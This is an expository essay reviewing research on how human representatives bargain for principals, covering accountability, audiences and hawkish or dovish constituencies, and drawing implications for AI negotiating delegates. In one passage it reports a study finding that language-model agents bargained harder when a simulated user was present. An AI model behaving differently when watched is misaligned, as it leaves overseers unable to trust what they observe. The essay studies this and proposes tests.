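# How people bargain on behalf of others, and what it implies for AI delegates

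## What changes when someone else does the bargaining

Lawyers settle lawsuits for their clients, brokers sell houses for owners, union officials negotiate wages for members, and diplomats negotiate treaties for their governments. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom someone else negotiates. A principal that is a group, such as a union's members or a country's voters, is also called a *constituency*. A *representative* is a human who negotiates for a principal, and the *counterpart* is the negotiator on the other side.

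Most negotiation theory assumes two principals who deal with each other directly. In *Negotiating on Behalf of Others*, Mnookin and Susskind (1999) argue that most people negotiate for someone else, and that the theory must change substantially to account for this.

*AI delegates*, which are AI systems that negotiate for a principal, now do some of this work. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that when a firm authorises a language model to bargain with its suppliers, the model's offers and acceptances directly set the terms of real contracts. There is only recent evidence about AI delegates, but researchers have studied human representatives since the 1960s. The older evidence is hard to apply to AI because some of the findings result from the role of representative and others from the representative being human, with a salary, a reputation and a conscience.

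The research comes from several fields. Scholars of industrial relations wrote case studies of wage talks, social psychologists ran laboratory experiments, legal scholars and economists studied lawyers, brokers and their fees, and scholars of international relations studied treaties that a legislature must approve. Most of the experiments used students. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999), for example, reports an experiment in which 102 students with an average age of about 19 had fifteen minutes to agree on the terms of an advertisement. Students in such experiments have no career at risk, so the results give only indirect evidence about how career concerns affect negotiators.

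### A house sale between two principals

Suppose the owner of a house will take no less than $300,000 for it, and a buyer will pay no more than $330,000. These figures are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching handout, places this limit at the point where a party's best alternative to a deal becomes preferable to continuing to negotiate. The seller may have a firm offer of $300,000 from somebody else, and the buyer may have found an equally good house down the road for $330,000.

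The range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal is the *bargaining zone*, and here it is $30,000 wide. At $312,000, the seller is $12,000 better off than with no deal, and the buyer is $18,000 better off. If the seller's limit were $335,000, there would be no zone, and the talks would fail unless one side's limit changed.

A negotiation that ends without agreement is an *impasse*. An impasse is the right result when there is no bargaining zone, but a waste when there is one, because the two sides together lose $30,000. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why this can happen even to people who fully understand their situation. At any price inside the zone, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it, so the figures don't determine a single price. Each side concedes when it expects the other not to, so each has a reason to look immovable.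 If the seller swears never to go below $325,000, the buyer swears never to go above $305,000, and both can keep their word, the sale falls through.

So far the only issue is the price, and every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. This is *distributive bargaining*, the division of a fixed amount. The term comes from Walton and McKersie's 1965 book on labour negotiations, whose framework, according to MIT Sloan, applies to nearly any negotiation. The book also describes *integrative bargaining*, in which the parties trade across issues so that both gain. Rowe's examples for a house sale include the moving date and the curtains, which a seller may not care to take and a buyer may badly want. Suppose that staying until the end of the school year is worth $6,000 to the seller and costs the buyer only $1,000. With the later date, the seller could accept as little as $294,000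 and the buyer could pay as much as $329,000. The zone grows from $30,000 to $35,000, and the parties can divide the extra $5,000 between them.

To find that trade, someone has to mention the school year. But a buyer who learns how much the date matters to the seller can demand nearly $6,000 off the price in exchange for agreeing to it, while revealing nothing themselves. If both negotiators stay guarded to avoid this risk, they miss the trade.

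The problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game that legal scholars have used to model opposing lawyers and psychologists have used to compare groups with individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a prosecutor who makes the same offer to two accomplices, each of whom must choose without knowing the other's choice. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. House buyers and sellers can cooperate more easily than the prisoners because they can talk, put promises into a contract and sometimes expect to meet again.

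### What the representative brings

When the seller hires a broker, the house and the two reservation values stay the same, but the broker's information, pay, authority, audience and conscience can now affect the sale.

The broker knows what similar houses nearby have sold for and the seller knows about the school year, but each may be unaware of what the other knows. If the school year never comes up between them, the $5,000 from the later moving date is lost before the talks begin. Their incentives also differ, since a broker on commission typically earns nothing from an impasse and only a small part of any increase in the price. Economists study both differences in principal-agent theory. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *Principal Agent Theory* lists information, incentives, and preferences such as willingness to work as the ways an agent may differ from a principal.

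Authority is also divided. An owner can agree to sell the house, subject to the paperwork, but a broker who says yes may only be agreeing to take the offer back to the owner, who can refuse it or ask for more.

The broker must also answer to the seller, who will at some point ask why the price was not higher. Researchers call this *accountability*. The representative must justify the result to a principal, who judges it and rewards or punishes the representative. *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict* (Lingo, Fisher and McGinn, 2012) describes representatives who try to build a working relationship with the counterpart while keeping their credibility with people absent from the negotiation. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that representatives used threats and pressure partly to signal concern for the people they represented.

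The effect of conscience is harder to measure. Suppose a house's cellar floods every spring. An owner who hides this from a buyer lies for their own profit. A broker who hides it lies mostly for the owner's profit and may think of it as loyalty, while the owner never has to lie to anyone. But a different broker might refuse to tell a lie that the owner would have told without much thought.

In experiments reported in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992), properties sold for more when the parties used an agent than when they dealt directly, but more of the negotiations ended in impasse. Whether this benefits the seller depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that having no deal is worth $300,000 to the seller, that a direct sale is certain to go through at $312,000, and that a broker would get $318,000, ignoring commission.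 The broker raises the seller's gain from a sale from $12,000 to $18,000, so hiring one is worthwhile if more than two in three sales still go through. The buyer does worse with the broker, either paying more or losing the purchase.

Lingo and colleagues found no such difference in 34 face-to-face negotiations between a town and a logging company. Individuals bargained for themselves in nine of these, representatives bargained for three-person groups in fifteen, and whole teams bargained in ten. Neither the joint value of the deals nor its division differed significantly. Representatives reported somewhat less trust in the other side than principals did (4.62 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale), though the overall difference in trust among the three arrangements fell just short of statistical significance. With so few negotiations, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect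 on outcomes, so it does little to undermine the result of Bazerman and colleagues. It does give some idea of how talks between representatives go wrong, since the most common pattern in those talks was a mismatch between the two sides, often with one haggling while the other tried to cooperate.

### Rules, beliefs and stakes

Whether we should expect a finding about human representatives to hold for an AI delegate depends on what caused it. There are three main possible causes.

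A *rule effect* comes from the structure of the bargaining and would appear whoever negotiated. Schelling gives the example of an agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay $16,000 for a house "but not a cent more". The directors cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all this. In the sale above, the equivalent would be a buyer's agent with a ceiling of $305,000 and a buyer whom nobody can reach until the seller has to decide. The seller would do better to take $305,000 than lose the sale, so the buyer would get $25,000 of the $30,000 zone.

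Rule effects should carry over to an AI delegate, because a program that cannot sign above $305,000 leaves the seller with the same choice as a human agent with that limit. The same conditions also apply. The seller must know about the limit, believe in it, and not already have made a binding commitment to a higher price. The principal must also be out of reach, which may be hard to arrange with an AI delegate. If the buyer can raise the limit by typing one sentence, they have not given up much freedom, and a sensible seller will ask them to raise it.

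A *belief effect* comes from what the negotiator thinks the principal wants. Gelfand and Realo describe a 1973 experiment by Benton and Druckman, who told some representatives to cooperate, told others to compete, and gave the rest no instructions. Those without instructions bargained much like those told to compete. They seem to have assumed that their group wanted toughness, which in negotiation research means high demands, few or small concessions, and pressure tactics such as threats.

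An AI delegate faces the same gap whenever its principal says only "sell my house." How it bargains then depends on what it infers the owner wants, which might be the highest possible price, a quick sale, or good relations with buyers who will live next door to the owner's sister. There is no reason to expect it to guess as Benton and Druckman's participants did, and clear instructions could remove the effect.

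A *stake effect* comes from the negotiator's own income, reputation, career, need for approval or feelings. Schelling observed that union officials sometimes stir up their members before wage talks. If they want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60, they persuade the members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. Management then faces officials who cannot accept less, because they no longer control the members or would lose their positions.

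Schelling mentions the two reasons together, but they are different kinds of cause, and we can separate them by imagining a different negotiator. If the members would strike over $1.70 no matter who agreed to it, a replacement would face the same constraint, and the effect is a rule effect. If the only obstacle is that the officials would lose their jobs, a negotiator about to retire could accept $1.70, and the effect is a stake effect. An AI delegate has no job to lose, so a stake effect should be absent unless something else creates similar pressure, such as legal liability for the company that runs the system or a public record of its past deals.

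Experiments often mix these causes. In the high-accountability condition of Gelfand and Realo's laboratory study, each student had to write a one-page defence of the deal for a "manager", who would then evaluate the student and decide how many of the lottery tickets earned in the negotiation the student would get. A student who bargained harder might have been guessing at what the manager would admire, which is a belief effect, or might have wanted the tickets, which is a stake effect. Comparing these students with unaccountable ones cannot by itself separate the two effects.

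Language models learn from text by and about people, including people who bargain for others. A model may therefore show an *imitated effect*, a human pattern that it reproduces from its training text even though what causes the pattern in people is absent. For example, it might bargain like a union official with an election coming up, although it has no election to win.

It is hard to prove that AI delegates are imitating human bargainers. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that language-model agents generally bargained harder when a simulated user took part than when they had only written instructions, but the experiments do not fully explain why. Human-looking results are weak evidence of imitation, since *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people and models can reach similar overall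 outcomes through quite different behaviour. In that study, people made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Whether imitation is the cause matters in practice because a habit picked up from text might disappear with the next version of the model or a differently worded prompt, whereas a ceiling on a delegate's authority keeps working for as long as it is in place.

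## Whether accountability makes representatives tougher

In laboratory studies, accountability usually means that representatives must justify the deal to their principal, who evaluates it and controls their rewards. In Gelfand and Realo's experiment, the accountable students faced all three conditions and a second group faced none. The experimenters promised the second group that the deal would stay confidential, that the manager would not judge it, and that student and manager would share the tickets equally.

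A broker selling a house faces looser versions of the same pressures, for example when the seller decides whether to recommend the broker to a neighbour. But these pressures don't in themselves favour toughness, since a seller could also praise a broker for a quick and friendly sale. To conclude that accountability makes representatives tougher, we need an assumption about what principals like.

### The classic argument

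The classic argument is that representatives want their principal's approval but rarely know exactly what would earn it. Most guess that the principal wants to win, and a concession looks like losing. Accountable representatives therefore concede less and make threats sooner than people who answer to nobody. When both sides do this, some deals that would have suited everyone fall through.

The choice that earns a representative approval may not be the one that best serves the principal. Suppose the broker in the house sale has an offer of $312,000 and could hold out for $318,000, with an even chance of losing the buyer. If the buyer leaves, the seller will get $300,000. Accepting the offer therefore gains the seller $12,000 for certain, while holding out gains $9,000 on average, so the seller should want the broker to accept. But if the seller would blame the broker for a low price and the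 buyer for a lost sale, the broker is safer holding out. Gelfand and Realo cite a similar result from a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson. Accountable representatives who had to allocate resources leaned towards the rule they thought would please their constituents, rather than the one that would have helped those constituents most.

Some of the evidence for the guess about winning comes from Gruder (1971), *Relationships with opponent and partner in mixed-motive bargaining*. Gelfand and Realo report that Gruder's representatives thought their constituents were much keener to win than they were themselves. If representatives and constituents come from the same pool of students and are assigned their roles at random, the representatives probably overestimate the difference.

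Benton and Druckman (1974), in *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations*, studied how representatives bargain when they know what their constituents want. Eighty pairs of female undergraduates bargained over a reward, either for themselves alone or for a constituent as well. Representing somebody made the bargaining more competitive overall, but less so when a constituent pressed for cooperation, even if only one of the two representatives was under that pressure. This appears to be the experiment that Gelfand and Realo date to 1973, in which representatives without instructions bargained much like those told to compete.

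Other experiments found the behaviour the argument predicts. In Benton's 1972 experiment, accountable representatives rejected more offers, made fewer concessions, took longer and reached more lopsided deals. Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer found in 1981 that accountability increased threats and fixed commitments, and lowered outcomes in a task where both sides could have gained by trading. *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Deemen and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which students formed coalitions in groups of three. Accountable students more often left somebody out, and more often ended with no agreement. Gelfand and Realo note that several researchers considered results like these consistent enough to advise representatives to avoid evaluation if they could.

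### How large the effect is

The psychologists Blake and Mouton, who had studied contests between groups since the early 1960s, went further in a 1989 review, tracing the competitiveness of representatives to loyalty to their group. In *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, Druckman (1993) objected that their experiments had combined representation with other things that make people stubborn, such as planning a strategy beforehand or facing an all-or-nothing problem. If representation is the main cause, experiments that vary it should produce bigger differences than experiments that vary something else.

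To check this, Druckman did a meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments published from 1965 to 1991. Druckman grouped the experiments by what they varied, which gave eight variables, including representation, deadlines and how people prepared. Each experiment compared two conditions. Druckman converted each result into a correlation between the condition and how far people yielded, then averaged the correlations for each variable. A correlation of 0 would mean that the condition had no effect on how far people yielded, and 1 that it determined this completely.

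Representation came seventh of the eight, with an average correlation of .24. Preparation, meaning whether bargainers had planned a strategy beforehand or only studied the issues, tied for first at .39 with orientation, meaning whether they saw the negotiation as a contest or as something to work out together. If all the bargainers were sorted into a more stubborn half and a more yielding half, a correlation of .24 would put roughly 62% of representatives in the stubborn half, against 38% of people bargaining for themselves. At .39, the split would be about 70% to 30%.

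One experiment, reported in Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (1984), lowers the average for representation. Its correlation was −.46, meaning that representatives yielded more than the comparison group. Without it, the average rises to .30 and representation moves up to sixth place. Representatives also took longer to settle, with an average correlation of .26, but deadlines had a much larger effect on speed, at .43.

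Representing others seems to make people yield less, but it is probably not the main cause of stubbornness. Gruder's experiment also suggests this. Accountability had correlations of .24 and .34 on two measures, while whether the opponent was fair or exploitative had a correlation of .54.

The exact ranking deserves less trust than the averages. It rests on about a dozen experiments on representation, with results from −.46 to .53, and Druckman warns that there were too few per variable to test whether the averages really differ. Druckman also took part in about half of those experiments and had taken a position in the debate. *On the effects of group representation* (1971), a comment on two conflicting early experiments, concluded that neither clearly showed an effect of representation by itself. In a retrospective talk, *Justice Turning Points and Bridging Research and Practice*, Druckman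 described the meta-analysis as more or less confirming a 1960s dissertation, which had found that the situation and people's attitudes mattered more than the role. Still, Druckman's own experiments include some of the strongest effects of representation as well as one of the weakest, so there is no obvious sign of bias.

Druckman then compared the experiments with the largest and smallest effects and found that representation mattered more when representatives had teammates in the room, answered to a superior, or came to compete. Hermann and Kogan (1967), in *Negotiation in Leader and Delegate Groups*, compared ten groups of leaders with ten groups of delegates who had started from matching positions. The delegates yielded less, with a correlation of .39. They didn't take longer on average, but their talks tended to be either short or long, and the slow delegates were less satisfied with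 their leaders. In Druckman's own 1967 experiment, where representatives had no superior to answer to, the correlation was only .05.

Druckman also suggested that representatives hold out more when there is no obvious compromise. This is hard to reconcile with Hermann and Kogan's result, since their delegates could settle without seeming to give away too much but still yielded less than leaders did.

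All these comparisons are explanations after the fact, and the published version, Druckman's *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1994), casts doubt on part of them. It treats accountability as a ninth variable, separate from representation. Both had significantly weaker effects than orientation, preparation, time pressure and the distance between opening positions. Strong pressure to answer to constituents did not make the effects any larger. This weakens the case that representatives are tougher because a superior has power over them.

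Telling representatives what their principal wants seems to change their behaviour much more than merely giving them a principal. A cooperative or competitive orientation made the most difference when constituents or experimenters communicated it to the bargainers. In a 1971 experiment by Organ, people higher up in a simulated organisation told representatives just before the talks whether to cooperate or compete, and these instructions correlated with yielding at .66. That is the largest result in its category, so a typical instruction probably has less effect. The overall pattern supports the classic argument against Blake and Mouton's. If representatives are tough mainly because they guess that somebody wants toughness, a different message should change how they bargain.

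### When accountability makes people cooperate

If representatives are guessing what their principals would approve of, people who grew up with different norms should guess differently. Gelfand and Realo tested this with *collectivism*, the degree to which people define themselves by their relationships and value harmony within their group. They expected collectivists to assume that a principal would approve of cooperation. They studied 102 students, 66 white American and 36 Asian American, a mix they chose to get a wide range of scores on a sixteen-item collectivism questionnaire. The analysis used the scores rather than ethnicity.

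The pairs had to agree on an advertisement's discount, number of colours, payment date and circulation. On the discount and the colours, one side's gain was the other's loss. The pairs could trade payment date against circulation, because one side cared more about the payment date and the other about circulation. Each member of a pair that traded fully earned 6,200 points, and the average was about 5,800.

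The effect of accountability depended on how collectivist the negotiators were. Among accountable pairs, the more collectivist ones went into the negotiation more willing to concede, reported more cooperation and earned more points. Among unaccountable pairs, all three relationships were reversed. In a second study, 109 students in the United States and Estonia read about a similar negotiation and predicted how it would go. Students with higher collectivism scores expected more cooperation when they were accountable and less when they were not.

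The reversal, in which unaccountable collectivists cooperated less than everyone else, is hard to explain if accountability only amplifies whatever the representative thinks the principal approves of. In that case, collectivists without accountability should have been about as cooperative as everyone else, or slightly more so. Gelfand and Realo suggest that people without an audience feel released from the norm and do what it normally discourages. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The experiment had only 51 pairs, the students reported on their own cooperation, and a collectivism score might stand in for some other trait. Each student also faced an opponent of the same sex and ethnic background, and Gelfand and Realo suspect that accountable collectivists might compete with an outsider.

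The prospect of future dealings can also change the effect, which probably explains Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's reversed result. Their accountable participants were under heavy pressure because, according to Simões (2011) in *Outcome and process accountability in negotiation*, the owner of the company they represented would write an assessment of them and decide how to divide the real money they earned. When such negotiators also have reason to care about the other side, for instance because they expect to work together later, accountability can lead to better deals for both. On the theory that Simões discusses, accountability stops representatives from simply giving in and concern for the counterpart stops them from making threats, so they look for trades, like the later moving date in the house sale. Druckman's simpler explanation is that these representatives did yield, because they had a cooperative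 outlook and wanted to settle.

Deadlines can make representatives tougher. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, used a game with the structure of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. Under time pressure, people who bargained for themselves became less competitive and more likely to agree, while those accountable to constituents competed harder and reached impasse more often. Perhaps representatives in a hurry fall back on the conduct that is easiest to defend, and standing firm is easier to explain than a complicated trade. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, but it does show why setting a deadline may backfire when the negotiators are representatives.

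### Hawks and doves

Researchers can also set the principal's wishes directly by giving representatives a *hawkish* constituency, which demands toughness, or a *dovish* one, which favours cooperation. *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* reports that representatives of doves exchanged more information, used fewer pressure tactics, and reached better agreements with fewer impasses. Real constituencies are usually divided, and hawks seem to have disproportionate influence. Steinel and colleagues found in 2009 that even a hawkish minority makes representatives more competitive.

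A dovish constituency is less of an advantage when the other side has a hawkish one. In experiments from 2021, students negotiated an employment contract as union and management after reading messages from supposed constituents. In the first experiment, both representatives had the same kind of constituency. Of the 93 pairs, 13 hawkish pairs and four dovish pairs ended in impasse on a task that allowed trades. In the second experiment, one representative in each pair had hawkish constituents and the other had dovish ones. On the same task, the hawks' representatives averaged 764 points and the doves' representatives 576, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The hawks' representatives also did better on a purely distributive task, by 651 points to 507, and that difference was clear.

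These averages form a prisoner's dilemma between the two principals. On the task that allowed trades, two dovish constituencies got about 673 points each, and two hawkish ones about 634. But a principal did better with hawkish messages whether the other constituency was dovish (764 points against 673) or hawkish (634 against 576). The averages come from two separate experiments, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. They suggest why a principal might ask for toughness even when toughness on both sides leaves both principals worse off. Telling the representatives that they would negotiate with the same person again made no difference in either experiment, perhaps because a second round is also a second chance to win.

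The last experiment in the set comes close to a direct test of the amplifier idea. In it, 319 people played a lawyer selling a patent licence for a client whose email was either hawkish or dovish. Some read that pleasing the client would help the firm's reputation and that the client would fill in a satisfaction survey. Others read that pleasing the client wasn't so important and that there would be no survey. The rest read nothing about either. If accountability amplifies the principal's wishes, it should make lawyers with hawkish clients tougher and those with dovish clients softer.

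Lawyers who knew there would be no survey set their lowest acceptable fee roughly $100,000 lower than the other lawyers did, on a scale from $500,000 to $2.5 million, and the drop was about equal for both kinds of client. The effect was small and borderline statistically significant, and accountability had no detectable effect on first counteroffers. The wording also changed more than accountability, since telling lawyers that pleasing the client isn't so important comes close to giving them permission not to try. But if the result holds, the amplifier idea needs a correction, because even a dovish client wants a good price. Representatives have beliefs about both the manner and the result their principal would like, and accountability can make them insist on a higher price without making them less friendly.

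People who read nothing about accountability felt nearly as accountable as those who expected a survey, scoring 5.2 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Those who read that accountability didn't matter scored 3.8. Apparently, being a representative makes people feel accountable unless they are told otherwise.

### Answering for the process

The representatives discussed so far had to answer for what they got, which researchers call *outcome accountability*. A principal can also ask them to answer for how they bargained, which is called *process accountability*. In 1992, Simonson and Staw found that people who had to answer for outcomes were more likely to stick with a failing course of action than people who had to answer for how they decided. People who expect questions about their method have less reason to defend past choices and more reason to check the facts.

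Simões tested both kinds of accountability on 88 professionals who negotiated regularly at work. They formed 44 pairs, each with a job candidate and an employer's representative who had to settle five terms of employment. Everyone had instructions to cooperate and expected to work with the other person the next day. Some also expected experts to examine the quality of their agreement, some the way they negotiated, some both, and some neither.

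Pairs who were accountable for neither outcome nor process earned an average of 916 points between them. Pairs accountable only for outcome earned 968, which was not significantly more. Those accountable only for process earned 1,150, and those accountable for both earned 1,326. Process accountability seems to have helped negotiators understand the other side. After the talks, Simões had each negotiator estimate how much the counterpart valued each option, and scored the estimates for accuracy from 0 to 1. Negotiators accountable for process averaged .64, against .39 for the rest, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect of process accountability on joint gains.

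The weak result for outcome accountability conflicts with Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, since these negotiators also had reason to cooperate. Simões points out that they answered to unknown experts who had no money to hand out. They also split their gains more evenly. Simões suggests that the instructions to cooperate may have led them to think the experts wanted equal shares, so they looked for a fair split instead of a better deal. If so, they were acting on a guess about what their judges wanted, as Benton and Druckman's students had, though with a different idea of what that was.

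### What an AI delegate assumes

Whether accountability makes representatives tougher or softer, then, depends largely on what they believe about the principal. It is less certain how much of the effect's strength comes from the representative's own stakes. Bouwman and colleagues found that consequences such as sanctions made little difference when negotiations were repeated, which suggests that punishment isn't essential. But O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that accountable negotiators became competitive when they worked alone, while in teams the pressure spread across the members and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. This points to the representative's own stakes, because how responsible a person feels can change while the principal's wishes stay the same.

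An AI delegate has no lottery tickets to win, but it still has to decide how to bargain when its owner says only "sell my house". People in that position do what seems normal to them, and for many American students that was competing. A language model could have picked up the same assumption from text. It could just as easily have a softer default, as suggested by the bargaining study in which models accepted most offers. A delegate that wrongly assumes the owner wants to win may lose the buyer, and one that wrongly assumes the owner wants harmony may do as badly as the representatives of doves did against hawks.

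Benton and Druckman's design would be easy to repeat with a model. An experimenter could have it sell the same house with instructions to win, with instructions to cooperate, and with no instructions about style, to see whether its default is closer to the first or the second. The experimenter could then repeat each version with an added sentence saying that the owner will review the deal. If that sentence makes the model bargain harder only when it has no instructions about style, the model is probably treating the review as a clue to what the owner wants, and the owner can fix that by stating the style they want. If the model bargains harder even when clearly told to be accommodating, something else is causing it, and imitation of accountable people becomes a more plausible explanation.

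The owner could also borrow from Simões by asking the delegate to write down, before each offer, its estimate of what the buyer cares about and its reasons. Process accountability seems to have worked in people by making these estimates more accurate. The owner can ask a program for them directly, without making it accountable to experts.

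## Bargaining under the principal's eye

A seller can judge a broker by the sale price without hearing any of the talks. This is accountability without *surveillance*, which means watching the negotiation itself. A seller could also listen to every call without having any influence over the broker's pay or future work, which would be surveillance without accountability. Most principals do some of both, but accountability and surveillance put different pressures on a representative. A broker who answers only for the price can be friendly and frank in private, provided the price is good. If the seller is listening, the broker also has to consider how each question and concession sounds.

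Psychologists often explain this with *face*, the image of strength or competence that a negotiator wants others to hold. Deutsch (1961) reported in *The Face of Bargaining* that players in a two-person game had the most trouble agreeing when both could make threats. One likely reason is that giving way to a threat makes a person look weak.

### What people give up to save face

*Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971) describes a 1968 bargaining experiment by Brown in which an accomplice of the experimenter systematically exploited the participants. An audience told some participants that they looked foolish and weak, and others that they looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though it cost them some of their winnings.

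In 1970, Brown measured more directly how much money people would give up to avoid embarrassment. Druckman and Rozelle (1975) describe the experiment in *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*. Participants could earn a large sum by describing their feelings and demonstrating an embarrassing task in front of a panel, or a small sum by describing their feelings anonymously in writing. They gave up more money to avoid the panel when its members were there to evaluate them.

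Johnson tested whether concern for face also makes people defy threats. Twenty male students each played a nation racing a rival to goals worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points. Once a student had moved towards the 3,000-point goal, the rival, again an accomplice, sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points for going there. The fine would have cancelled the prize, so a student who believed the threat would do better to head for the 1,000-point goal.

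For ten of the students, a man plotted the moves on a large wall map, and nine of the ten gave way at once. For the other ten, an attractive woman plotted them, because earlier work suggested that male students would care more about how they looked in front of her. Two of these students gave way at once, four gave way later, and four never did. They also rated the rival as less greedy and more foolish than the first group did. Johnson took this to mean that they saw the threat as a personal attack instead of a move in a contest for money. The experiment was tiny, and the woman's presence may have changed more than the students' concern for face, but the difference is very large.

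Johnson's practical advice was to make threats in private. A representative might draw the opposite lesson and invite the principal to watch, since a negotiator who can't back down without humiliation is harder to push. McGraw Hill's *Chapter summary* for a negotiation textbook lists both tactics. Negotiators can limit their own concessions by letting their constituents watch, or help both sides concede more by keeping audiences out.

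### Separating watching from judging

Druckman and Rozelle came close to varying surveillance alone. They asked 196 students to prepare for a debate on a religious question, such as whether Jesus was born of a virgin, and assigned each student a position opposed to their own. Students could instead defend a milder position or their own, but the instructions warned that either choice might make them lose the contest. All of them expected to be judged on how far they moved their opponent. Half expected to debate in private and report the result. The others expected the experimenter or their teammates to watch and give them feedback on their performance.

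On average, students who expected an audience were willing to move 63% of the way from their own view to the assigned one, compared with 49% for those who expected privacy. With an audience, 55% accepted the assigned position in full and 27% refused to move at all, compared with 44% and 43% in private. Whether students represented a team or only themselves made no significant difference. Druckman and Rozelle suggested that representatives may stick to their side's position mainly because they expect their performance to be evaluated, and not because they represent somebody.

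This conclusion has two problems. The debate never took place, so the experiment measured only what students said they would defend. The audience was also there to judge, so students who had one faced an extra evaluation as well as more observers. The professionals in Simões's experiment who expected experts to examine how they negotiated reached better deals. Perhaps the two groups had different ideas of what their judges would admire. Simões's professionals had instructions to cooperate, while the students were preparing to win an argument, and those with an audience saw the debate more as a win-lose contest. However, students' views of the debate barely predicted which position they chose, so this explanation is incomplete.

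The effect on the students was also small. Druckman converts it to a correlation of .18, compared with .39 for Brown's 1970 experiment, and attributes the difference to the stakes. Brown's participants faced real embarrassment and could lose money, while the students had no money at stake and little commitment to the positions they defended. That is plausible, but embarrassment and money both differed between the experiments, so we can't tell which mattered more. Chance could also explain the difference, since Brown's result comes from only forty-odd people.

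The average correlation for visibility in the meta-analysis is .28, based on five experiments, but only two of these seem to have varied whether constituents watched a negotiation. Brown's participants in 1970 were not negotiating, and Druckman and Rozelle's students never reached their debate. A 1981 experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer varied accountability and "visual access", which Druckman lists as teammates' view of the talks. Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues interpret it the same way in *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's work, and report that negotiators whose constituents could see them used more threats and arguments and tried harder to raise their own status, even when they were not accountable for the settlement. But visual access in this experiment seems to have meant that the two negotiators could see each other instead of talking across a barrier,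 in which case the comparison shows the effect of seeing an opponent rather than of being watched by a principal.

The two remaining experiments give very similar results. In Organ's 1971 experiment, representatives yielded less when constituents watched, with a correlation of .27. The constituents' instructions to cooperate or compete had a much larger effect than whether they watched.

Pruitt, Carnevale and colleagues studied surveillance and gender in 1986, with correlations of .28 and .29. Putnam and colleagues appear to describe this experiment, although they credit the finding to another paper from the same year. Men relied on contentious tactics when constituents watched, but without surveillance women were more contentious than men. The pattern makes more sense if people do what they think their audience expects, and if these participants thought audiences expected toughness from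 men but not from women. If an audience only made everyone afraid of looking weak, it should have pushed men and women in the same direction. On this reading, surveillance works partly through people's beliefs about what the audience expects, and concern for face gives them a reason to act on those beliefs.

### How a watched negotiator misses a trade

Tough tactics do particular damage when the parties could gain by trading. To arrange for the seller to stay until the end of the school year, the broker in the house sale has to tell the buyer that the seller wants the later date. This is ordinary in private, but when the seller is listening it can sound like giving away a weakness, while a threat to walk away sounds like working hard for the seller. The broker also needs to find out what the buyer cares about, but asking the buyer sympathetic questions may not sound like hard work either.

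Sometimes the parties lose the whole deal because of the missing information. Suppose the seller still wants at least $300,000, but the buyer will pay no more than $297,000. With the usual moving date, there is no bargaining zone. The later date is worth $6,000 to the seller and costs the buyer $1,000, so with that date the seller would accept $294,000, the buyer would pay up to $296,000, and a sale is possible. A broker who says nothing about the school year will reach an impasse, and the seller who was listening may think the broker fought hard.

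The evidence for this explanation is indirect. *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* links sharing information and avoiding pressure tactics to better deals, but that experiment varied what constituents wanted, not whether they watched. A direct test would compare how often watched and unwatched representatives revealed their priorities, then check whether any difference accounted for the missed trades.

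### Open and closed doors

Diplomats face the same problem on a larger scale. In 1918 Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", but in Paris the following year he and the other leaders settled much of the peace in private. Druckman points out that a compromise may look much worse when made in public than when made in secret. In a simulated conference on industrial emissions, scientists and diplomats judged the amount of media coverage a particularly important influence on their later decisions. Laboratory bargainers have less reason to care about visibility, so laboratory experiments may underestimate its effect on diplomats.

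*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare bargaining in public with bargaining in private. Publicity disciplines disloyal representatives, because constituents can see whose interests they are serving. But it also encourages posturing, and even loyal representatives may make overly aggressive demands because a sensible compromise could look like disloyalty.

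This argument holds only if constituents are unsure whether their representative shares their aims, and the representative cares what they conclude, for example because they can vote the representative out. The representative must also know something that constituents don't, such as how much the other side will concede. Otherwise constituents could tell a wise concession from a betrayal, and posturing would gain the representative nothing.

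Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and in a more recent dispute over opening the deliberations of the European Union's Council of Ministers. These disputes were about whether to allow publicity, so they may be better evidence of what politicians expected from it than of how it changed their bargains.

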